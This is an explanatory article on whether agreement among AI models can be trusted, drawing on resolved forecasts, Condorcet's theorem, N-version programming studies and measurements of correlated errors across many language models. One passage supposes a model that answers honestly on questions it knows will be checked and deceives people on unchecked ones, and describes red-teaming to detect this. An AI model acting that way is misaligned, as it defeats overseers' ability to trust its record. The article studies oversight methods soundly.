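# Calibrating trust in agreement among AI models on questions that later resolve

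## What it means to calibrate trust in agreement

Calibrating trust in agreement means measuring how often AI models that agree turn out to be right on questions that later resolve, then using that record to decide how far to believe them on questions that won't. Suppose five language models from five companies all say that a particular AI system is not conscious. No laboratory test can currently settle the question, and a mistake in either direction could be grave. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, mentions both mistakes: people might give the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or fail to treat digital minds with the dignity they deserve. The five matching answers could be almost as good evidence as five separate investigations, or no better than a single answer.

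A *panel* is a group of models that each receive the same question separately. Their *consensus* is the answer most of them give or, if they reply with probabilities, the median or mean of those probabilities. The *agreement level* is the share of the panel that gives the consensus answer, so it is 0.6 when three out of five models give it. For forecasts, it is how close the probabilities are to each other. *Self-consistency* is how often a single model gives its most common answer when asked the same question many times. A fair amount of the published evidence is about self-consistency and may not apply to panels.

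### The proposal in three steps

1. Put a set of questions to the panel and record its answers before the truth is known.
2. Once the questions resolve, compute how often the consensus was right at each agreement level.
3. Apply that frequency to questions that will not resolve.

If a panel was unanimous on 200 resolved questions and right on 180 of them, its next unanimous answer would get 90% confidence, even on a question nobody can check. The resolved questions make up the *calibration set*. The questions to which someone wants to apply the record make up the *target set*. So the quantity that a researcher can measure is

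P(correct | agreement level) on the calibration set,

and the quantity that the user needs is

P(correct | agreement level) on the target set.

The central problem is the gap between these two probabilities. When they are equal, the reliability *transfers*.

Three kinds of questions later resolve. Forecasts resolve when the event happens or the stated date passes without it. Experiments resolve when scientists report a result that the models could not have read beforehand. Hard problems, such as open conjectures in mathematics, resolve when someone finds an answer that others can check, even if checking takes effort.

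No single source appears to state the whole proposal, which is best understood as a combination of ideas from several. Its first two steps are close to ordinary practice in machine learning. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) has several models solve each problem once, takes the most common answer, and treats the fraction of models that gave it as a confidence signal. The closest match to the last step is in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden on using AI to help people reach true beliefs. Finnveden would use forecasts one to twelve months ahead, which resolve soon enough to learn from, as a "lab" for forecasts more than a year ahead, which offer no ground truth to train on. The aim is to discover which arguments and which ways of working with AI tend to produce accurate forecasts.

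Finnveden carries across lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work well. He wants people to be able to understand these lessons because he expects understandable ones to generalise more sensibly. A record of how often a panel was right at a given level of agreement lacks that advantage. Anyone can compute it, but a rate of 90% doesn't show why the panel was right, and so doesn't show when it will stop being right. *Project ideas* also argues for starting early, because trust and reputation take a long time to build, so an institution that people ought to trust many years from now may need to begin its track record now.

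A similar, older approach is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried out with the models available at the time. Non-experts work with a capable but untrustworthy model on questions beyond their own knowledge, and someone who knows the answers later checks how well they did. The assumption behind both approaches is that a method that works when answers can be checked should also work when they can't.

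Recording answers before the truth is known takes care. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a single model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, drew up 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. Eight already had solutions, though the model's list described five of them as open. The researchers removed all eight, along with other problems whose wording had missed the intended question, which left 87. For forecasts, researchers can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after a model's training data end, but Forethought points out that any news article supplied as background may have changed since it was first published and may reveal the outcome.

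### Verified labels

The second step requires a *verified label* for each question, meaning that a check independent of the panel has established whether the answer is right or wrong. Some studies of consensus don't use verified labels. Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, had four models take turns writing doctoral-level probability questions for the other three to answer. All three answering models chose the same option on 74.0% of the questions that Gemini wrote and on 49.5% of those that LLaMA wrote. The study calls a consensus reliable when it matches the answer of the model that wrote the question. Amiri-Margavi, Jebellat and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Answer Reliability Through Inter-Model Consensus of Large Language Models*, use the same rule for statistics questions. But the question-writer is a fourth model, so its agreement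 raises the agreement level without establishing whether the answer is true.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found that three language models agreed with one another more than with reference labels when diagnosing what had gone wrong for pupils in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the reference labels, which human raters had settled by discussion. Before that discussion, the two human raters agreed with each other less than the models did, so the reference labels may be unreliable. This is a reason to prefer labels that come from the world, such as the outcome of an event, wherever they exist.

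Once the labels are available, the second step is simply to count how often the consensus was right at each level of agreement. *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark of causal analyses by language models, includes a small example. Human auditors, working blind, checked the consensus of four labelers on 30 papers. They agreed with it every time at least three labelers had chosen the same label, and 56% of the time when it rested on only a plurality. Thirty papers, split by strength of consensus, are far too few to estimate the 100% figure precisely, but the proposal needs results in this form.

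Another option when the true answer is unavailable is to look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) did this with GPT-4's forecasts, for example by asking separately for the probability that an event would occur and the probability that it would not. If the two do not add up to 100%, we know at least one is wrong without waiting for the outcome. The method finds errors with little effort, but it cannot supply the frequency that the proposal needs, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong throughout.

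### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance is calibrated on that small sample if eight of them happen, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if six do.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecaster who said 80% ten times and saw eight events happen scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. With six events, the score would be 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

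A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing events that will happen from events that won't. A second forecaster who gave 100% to the eight events that happened and 0% to the other two would also be calibrated, but would have a perfect Brier score of 0. The score is better because the Brier score has a second component besides calibration, which a prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) describes as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. (Forecasters call this component "resolution", which is unrelated to a question's resolving.) Similarly, if a panel of models were right 80% of the time both when unanimous and when split, its 80% record would be accurate, but the agreement level would add no information.

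Researchers check calibration on real data by sorting answers into bins by stated probability and counting how many in each bin were right. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that in the bin between 0.8 and 0.9, the best single model was right about 65% of the time, while a method that combined several models' answers was right about 78% of the time and so was better calibrated in this bin.

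A raw agreement level should not be treated as a probability of being right, because only labelled questions can show how often answers with that much agreement are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question fifty times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, random guessing would give the most common answer a share of about one quarter. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its self-consistency, read as a probability, had a Brier score of 0.42. These results come from repeated samples of one model that is no longer among the strongest, and a panel of models may do better.

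### Why agreement is evidence at all

The classical argument for trusting agreement is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It assumes that an odd number of solvers, three or more, answer a yes/no question, that each is right with the same probability *p* whichever answer is true, and that their errors are independent. If *p* is above one half but below 1, the majority is right more often than a single solver, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of solvers grows. If *p* is below one half but above 0, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the number of solvers grows.

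If three solvers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189, so a two-to-one answer is right with probability 0.441 / (0.441 + 0.189), or 70%. This is the same as for a single solver, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. The whole benefit of asking three solvers instead of one comes from the 37% of questions on which they are unanimous.

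If the questions are harder and each solver is right only 40% of the time, the three are still unanimous on 28% of questions, but the unanimous answer is right with probability 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.216), or about 23%. Someone who saw only the agreement level could not tell this case from the earlier one.

Agreement is better evidence of correctness when a question has more than two options, because wrong answers can scatter. If three solvers are each right 40% of the time on a question with four options, and their errors are spread evenly, each picks any given wrong option 20% of the time. All three then agree on the correct answer with probability 0.064 and on some wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.2³ = 0.024, so a unanimous answer is right about 73% of the time. Liu relies on this splitting of votes among wrong answers.

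All of these sums assume independence, meaning that on a given question one solver's mistake leaves the chance of another's unchanged.

### How far apart the two probabilities can lie

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per question from a medical question-answering system built on one small language model. On MedQA, a standard set of medical questions, the eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A clinician who had learned from MedQA to put 87% confidence in unanimous answers would find them right only 21% of the time on the harder questions.

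Eight samples of a small model are a poor stand-in for a panel, and the harder set is an extreme case, so the drop may be much smaller for strong and varied models, but the same logic applies to them. Wang and colleagues use labelled questions to set a threshold for answering, with a mathematical guarantee on the error rate. The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution. A slightly weaker form of this assumption, usually called *exchangeability*, is that shuffling the two sets together would not change their joint distribution. There is little reason to assume this for questions that nobody can check, since they may differ from resolvable ones in more than their lack of an answer.

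Average accuracy also doesn't show how far to trust a unanimous answer. Liu's panel of four models from different developers did better overall on a sample from MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, than on GPQA, but it was also unanimously wrong more often. The panel reached a correct consensus on 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 36.9% of the GPQA questions. (Both figures look low for models of that strength, so their absolute size deserves caution.) All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 3.0% of the GPQA questions.

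For some targets, the probability we want is hard even to define. Forethought distinguishes very long-run forecasts, which have a true answer we can't reach, from conceptual work, where it is unclear what would make a clarification correct rather than just satisfying. The proposal has a clear meaning only for the long-run forecasts and similar questions. A model could also fail deliberately, by answering honestly on questions that will be checked and deceiving people only on those that won't. Finnveden would test for this by having a red team make models as subtly misleading as possible and seeing whether people who take the models' advice notice.

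Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case against relying on agreement in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They polled five open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on common sense, general facts, expert-level questions and forecasts. None of their five ways of combining answers consistently beat a single sample, and every method performed at chance on forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. When they gave models 32 random characters and told them to pick a letter from A to D, some pairs of models made correlated choices even though there was no right answer.

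A defender of the proposal can accept most of this, because the proposal does not assume that agreement is informative. If a panel's unanimous forecasts are right half the time, the second step will record 50%, and users will know to ignore them. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same work, also allows that polling may serve as a warning sign that a question needs extra checking. A result from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues is harder to accommodate. On a small set of yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, they found accuracy of 5.7%, when guessing would give 50%. Agreed answers to such questions are usually wrong, and a record gathered on easier questions would lead users to trust them. The researchers attribute the failure to errors that models share, whereas Condorcet's arithmetic assumes that errors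 are independent.

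## Twenty-seven programs written separately: why independent attempts fail together

Software engineers had to decide how far to trust agreement long before anyone could poll language models. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program for the same task without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system acts on the majority output. Similarly, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and counting an output as correct whenever both produced it, so that they would not have to work out the right answers. These uses depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

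### The experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Two earlier experiments had treated outputs as correct when the versions agreed, so they could easily have missed an error that both versions shared.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each run produced 241 yes/no results, including the launch decision. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set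 might have filtered out the shared faults that Knight and Leveson wanted to find.

They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been tested on several million cases. A program counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight programs failed.

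Some coincidences would happen by chance even if failures were independent. If program *i* fails with probability pᵢ, then under independence the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this comes to 127 expected coincidences, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. The observed number was about ten times as large. It lay 100.5 standard deviations above the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

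One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so by chance alone the two programs would usually have shared no failures.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the task required. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a line by checking the angle at one of them, but handled only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that put them on a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

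Failures can also coincide without a shared mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors still produced correlated failures, and concluded that some special-case inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Conversely, the shared cosine fault caused at least 71 failures in each of the four programs, but made more than one fail on the same input only eight times.

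### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual process with classroom programmers on a small task, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study, six teams had worked in six programming languages from a 64-page specification. The 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

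Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted faults but never tested whether failures coincided. They added that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. Their best evidence came from a separate study led by NASA, whose team included one of the critics. The researchers ran 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs, and they also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

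One of the criticisms bears directly on trusting agreement. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong output only when the versions fail in similar ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has failed too, since it has to keep working. That is a good answer for an aircraft, but someone who treats agreement as evidence should side with Joseph here, because programs that fail in different ways disagree, and the disagreement is a warning. (On a single yes/no question, all wrong answers are the same, so the distinction disappears.)

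Voting reduced failures in the experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. But the failure rates Knight and Leveson published imply that the groups would have failed on only about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the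 circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Those 419 appear to be mostly shared failures, since each of the three programming languages had exactly 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed. Voting removes only the mistakes that one program in a group makes alone.

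Some shared failures may come from the question itself. Knight and Leveson thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, but Ron and colleagues traced some of theirs to an ambiguity about how to compare angles. Language models that all read the same badly worded question are vulnerable in the same way.

### Why variation in difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why we should expect separate attempts to fail together. Let d(x) be the probability that a solver drawn at random from some population fails on input x, and let E be the average over the inputs encountered in use. A single solver then fails with probability E[d].

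Now draw two solvers separately. On a particular input neither affects the other, so both fail with probability d(x) × d(x) = d(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d),

where Var(d), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The second equality is just the definition of variance. Independence would give only the first term, (E[d])². A variance cannot be negative, so on average two solvers fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard. For *m* solvers the probability is E[d^m], which is also larger than (E[d])^m whenever difficulty varies.

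Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Suppose both have a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. When the first coin lands tails, the second condition is slightly more likely to hold, so the second coin is slightly more likely to land tails too. Similarly, one solver's failure is evidence that the question is hard, which makes the next solver more likely to fail.

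Solvers can fail together without communicating, sharing training or even making the same kind of mistake. Condorcet's arithmetic leaves this effect out because it uses the same *p* for every question.

Variation in difficulty can have a large effect. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000 on average, where no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

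### A record of 97% that hides 23%

Suppose three solvers answer yes/no questions. Each solver has a 5% chance of being wrong (d = 0.05) on 90% of the questions and a 60% chance (d = 0.6) on the other 10%. Each solver's average error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 10.5%.

All three are wrong with probability

E[d³] = 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.0217,

or about 2.2% of questions. Independence at the average error rate would give 0.105³, or about 0.12%, which is too low by a factor of almost 19. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1 × 0.4³ = 0.778. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.778 / (0.778 + 0.0217), or about 97%.

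| Questions | One solver wrong | All three right | All three wrong | Unanimous answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 90% | 5% | 85.7% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Hard 10% | 60% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 23% |
| All | 10.5% | 77.8% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Independence at the average error rate | 10.5% | 71.7% | 0.12% | 99.8% |

On the hard tenth, a unanimous answer is right only about 23% of the time, so a consensus with a good average record can still have a bad record on the hardest items. In a calibration set of 200 questions, easy and hard together, the three solvers would be unanimous about 160 times and wrong on about four of those. That record looks good, and unless the questions were also labeled by difficulty, nobody could see that nearly all the errors came from the hard tenth.

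The gap widens with nine solvers instead of three. Unanimous answers are then right 99.8% of the time overall but only 2.5% of the time on the hard tenth of questions, where unanimity becomes rare (about one question in a hundred).

The 97% is also specific to this mix of questions. With the same solvers, the figure drops to 81% if half of the target set is hard, and to 23% if all of it is. Tests that fit confidence on easier questions and apply it to harder ones therefore matter a great deal for the proposal. Software engineers ran into the same limit with single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that test cases have to be statistically representative of actual use, and that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its record in another.

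### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over solvers drawn from one population. A particular pair can do better, and two programs that fail on entirely separate inputs never fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the solvers deliberately use different methods, so that the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. If the two methods have difficulties d_A and d_B, the chance that both fail is

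E[d_A d_B] = E[d_A] E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B),

where the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the example above, two solvers of the same kind are both wrong on 3.8% of questions, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. If the second solver has the same error rates but finds a different tenth of the questions hard, both are wrong on only 0.8%. This reduction comes entirely from the change in which questions are hard, so a different name, maker or programming language helps only if it causes such a change.

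In the experiment with coding agents, using different agents mostly didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%). But all the programs were written for a single task, so shared failures across many language models and many questions are better evidence of whether models from different companies tend to fail on different questions.

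## Sixty-seven language models: how often all are wrong at once

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. The paper measures the *co-failure rate*, the share of questions that every model got wrong. Chen's interest is partly commercial, because companies combine models by letting them vote or by using a *router*, a program that chooses one model for each question, and the co-failure rate limits what they can gain.

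The argument for this limit is short. A vote or a router always returns an answer that some member of the panel gave. If every member is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too, so

accuracy of any vote or router ≤ 1 − co-failure rate.

If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to methods that produce a new answer, such as averaging numerical estimates, because the average of several wrong numbers can be right.

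### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Researchers usually report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs in the panel. Chen proves with a small example that this average cannot determine the co-failure rate when there are three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes/no questions in each of two cases.

| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
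|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases each model is wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on one question in four. Two independent models would be wrong together equally often (0.5 × 0.5), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate is 0% in case 1 and 25% in case 2. The three models are unanimous only on question 1, so someone who relies on their unanimous answer is always right in case 1 and always wrong in case 2.

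Real panels are unlikely to be this extreme, but Chen gives a simple reason to expect pairwise correlations to mislead. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. Then *m* models all fail with probability

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding another thousand models would leave the rate at 5.0%. The correlation between pairs of models reflects both π and α, but only π matters in a large panel.

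### The counts

| Test | Models | Questions that all models missed | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard (harder problems of the same kind) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (at most about 3%) |
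| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

On MATH-500, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and at least one of the 67 was right on 94.8% of the questions. All 67 were wrong on the other 5.2%, or 17 questions. Chen tested whether correlations between pairs of models would have predicted this rate by fitting a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, to each model's error rate and each pair's joint error rate. It predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the questions, or about 8.

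A simpler version of the same statistical model exactly predicts how often two language models are wrong together, but its prediction for all 67 is too low by a factor of about 2.5. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put this factor at 32 because it used a type of correlation that doesn't suit right/wrong data.

In its multiple-choice form, GPQA-Diamond had no question that every model missed. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all 18 models failed on 10 of 79 questions. The questions were also harder without options, since the average accuracy of the eleven models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%. But lucky guesses explain much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. A single correct guess keeps a question out of the count, even if the other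 51 models agree on the same wrong option. The count of zero is therefore very weak evidence of how often the consensus was wrong.

### Faulty questions and faulty graders

Every model can be marked wrong on a question because none knows the answer, the answer key is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the grader rejects a correct answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors in this way and finds that rule-based graders can miss a correct answer written in an equivalent form. Faults in the key, wording or grading are likely to be especially common among questions that all models miss, because a wrong key, for example, can cause every model to be marked wrong even when all of them answer correctly.

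Chen's checks are most convincing for the programming problems. Chen kept a problem only if the grader accepted a solution known to be correct, and allowed three times the official running time so that slow but correct programs would pass. For the written GPQA answers, five language models acted as judges and the majority decided, with no model judging its own answers. The number of questions that all models fail depends heavily on how many judges must accept an answer, rising from 3 of the 79 if one is enough to 19 if all five must agree.

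The MATH-500 figure is less secure. Chen regraded every answer after discovering that an earlier grader had misjudged wordy models, in one case by 26 percentage points, but reports no audit of the answer key. The best model's 83.6% also looks low for models from 2026 on problems of this level, so the grader may still be rejecting some correct answers. (A different grading rule for the same family of problems, which *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes, does not recognise every equivalent form of an answer.)

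Some of the 17 questions may be faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined 107 medical questions that twelve models had all missed. Claude Opus 5.5 audited them, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, checked every complaint. The two agreed that 65 of the 107 (61%) had a defect. Of those 65, they judged the answer key wrong in 18, and nearly all the others were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer.

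If the same share of Chen's 17 questions were defective, only about 7 would remain, and the co-failure rate would be about 2%, no higher than the pairwise prediction. (The prediction would also fall, because faulty questions inflate the correlations between pairs of models.) But medicine probably has more ambiguous questions than mathematics, and a language model used as an auditor may make the same errors it is supposed to catch.

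*Physics* (2025) reports a much lower rate. Two models from the Qwen family agreed 168 times on an answer that didn't match the answer key. The researchers checked 157 of these cases and confirmed only 6 errors in the key, though they had already audited it once.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for bad labels by finding questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. This method can detect little when every model misses a question, so people need to check those questions. Otherwise, a calibration set would count some correct unanimous answers as errors and make consensus look less reliable than it is.

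### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

Chen counts the questions on which all the models are wrong, whether or not they give the same answer. But someone relying on consensus needs to know how often the models give the same wrong answer, a distinction that also mattered in the dispute over N-version programming.

Yes/no questions are an extreme case, because models that are all wrong must give the same answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models were all wrong on 172 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems. Seventy-five of these asked whether a particular script is used for religion. All four models answered yes, and the reference answer was no.

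Mathematics may be at the other extreme. Liu's panel of four models, which agreed on a wrong answer to 3% of GPQA questions, never did so in 530 mathematics problems. Chen's 67 models were all wrong at once on about one mathematics question in twenty, so models that get a mathematics question wrong may mostly give different wrong answers, although the two studies used different models and problems. Some of the panel's six shared errors on GPQA may not be errors. In one, the panel answered 1,900 kJ/mol and the answer key has 11.44 kJ/g, which according to Liu is the same quantity per gram.

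Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of identical wrong answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

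The table shows how often two models are right when they agree on the answer to a four-option question, assuming that one model's being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong.

| Accuracy of each model | Same wrong option 33% of the time | Same wrong option 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 90% |
| 40% | 57% | 43% |

Shared wrong answers do more damage on hard questions, where agreement already means less.

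Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Models from the same company also matched more often. On HELM, sharing a company mattered less than accuracy, but on Hugging Face, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered more. One pair on HELM, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a panel that included both would effectively count one model twice. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

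Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As Kim and colleagues describe it, their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives each option.

The models also seem to repeat the mistakes they share when asked again. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%). Their separate answering habits would have produced a match only 38% of the time. On the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models, self-consistency averaged about 0.8 for both companies' models, so asking each model the same question repeatedly would not have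 exposed most of these errors.

### A vote that lost to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't explain how they calculated this figure. If it is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, the rate expected by chance is well above one third, and a question that only one model missed would count as perfect agreement.

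A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers attribute this to shared errors, but weak models are probably part of the reason, since several scored below 70% and their votes counted as much as the best model's. Chen found the same pattern on MMLU-Pro. Across all 455 three-model combinations from a pool of 15, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three.

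The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, so a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best might still prefer it.

Unanimous answers were right much more often than the vote. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so their unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. The rate would be higher if they chose different wrong options on any of the five. Manrique and colleagues found that one of the five questions referred to a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. Unanimous answers can therefore have a good record even on a test where models often make the same errors, but here the models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions.

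### Numerical answers

Averaging numerical answers can in principle cancel errors in opposite directions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Each of 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered each of 529 questions about 350 times.

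Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth. Using different models helped only a little. Their errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed the models' shared tendency to pull estimates towards about a million. By the researchers' measure, thirty answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so faulty reference answers were not the main cause.

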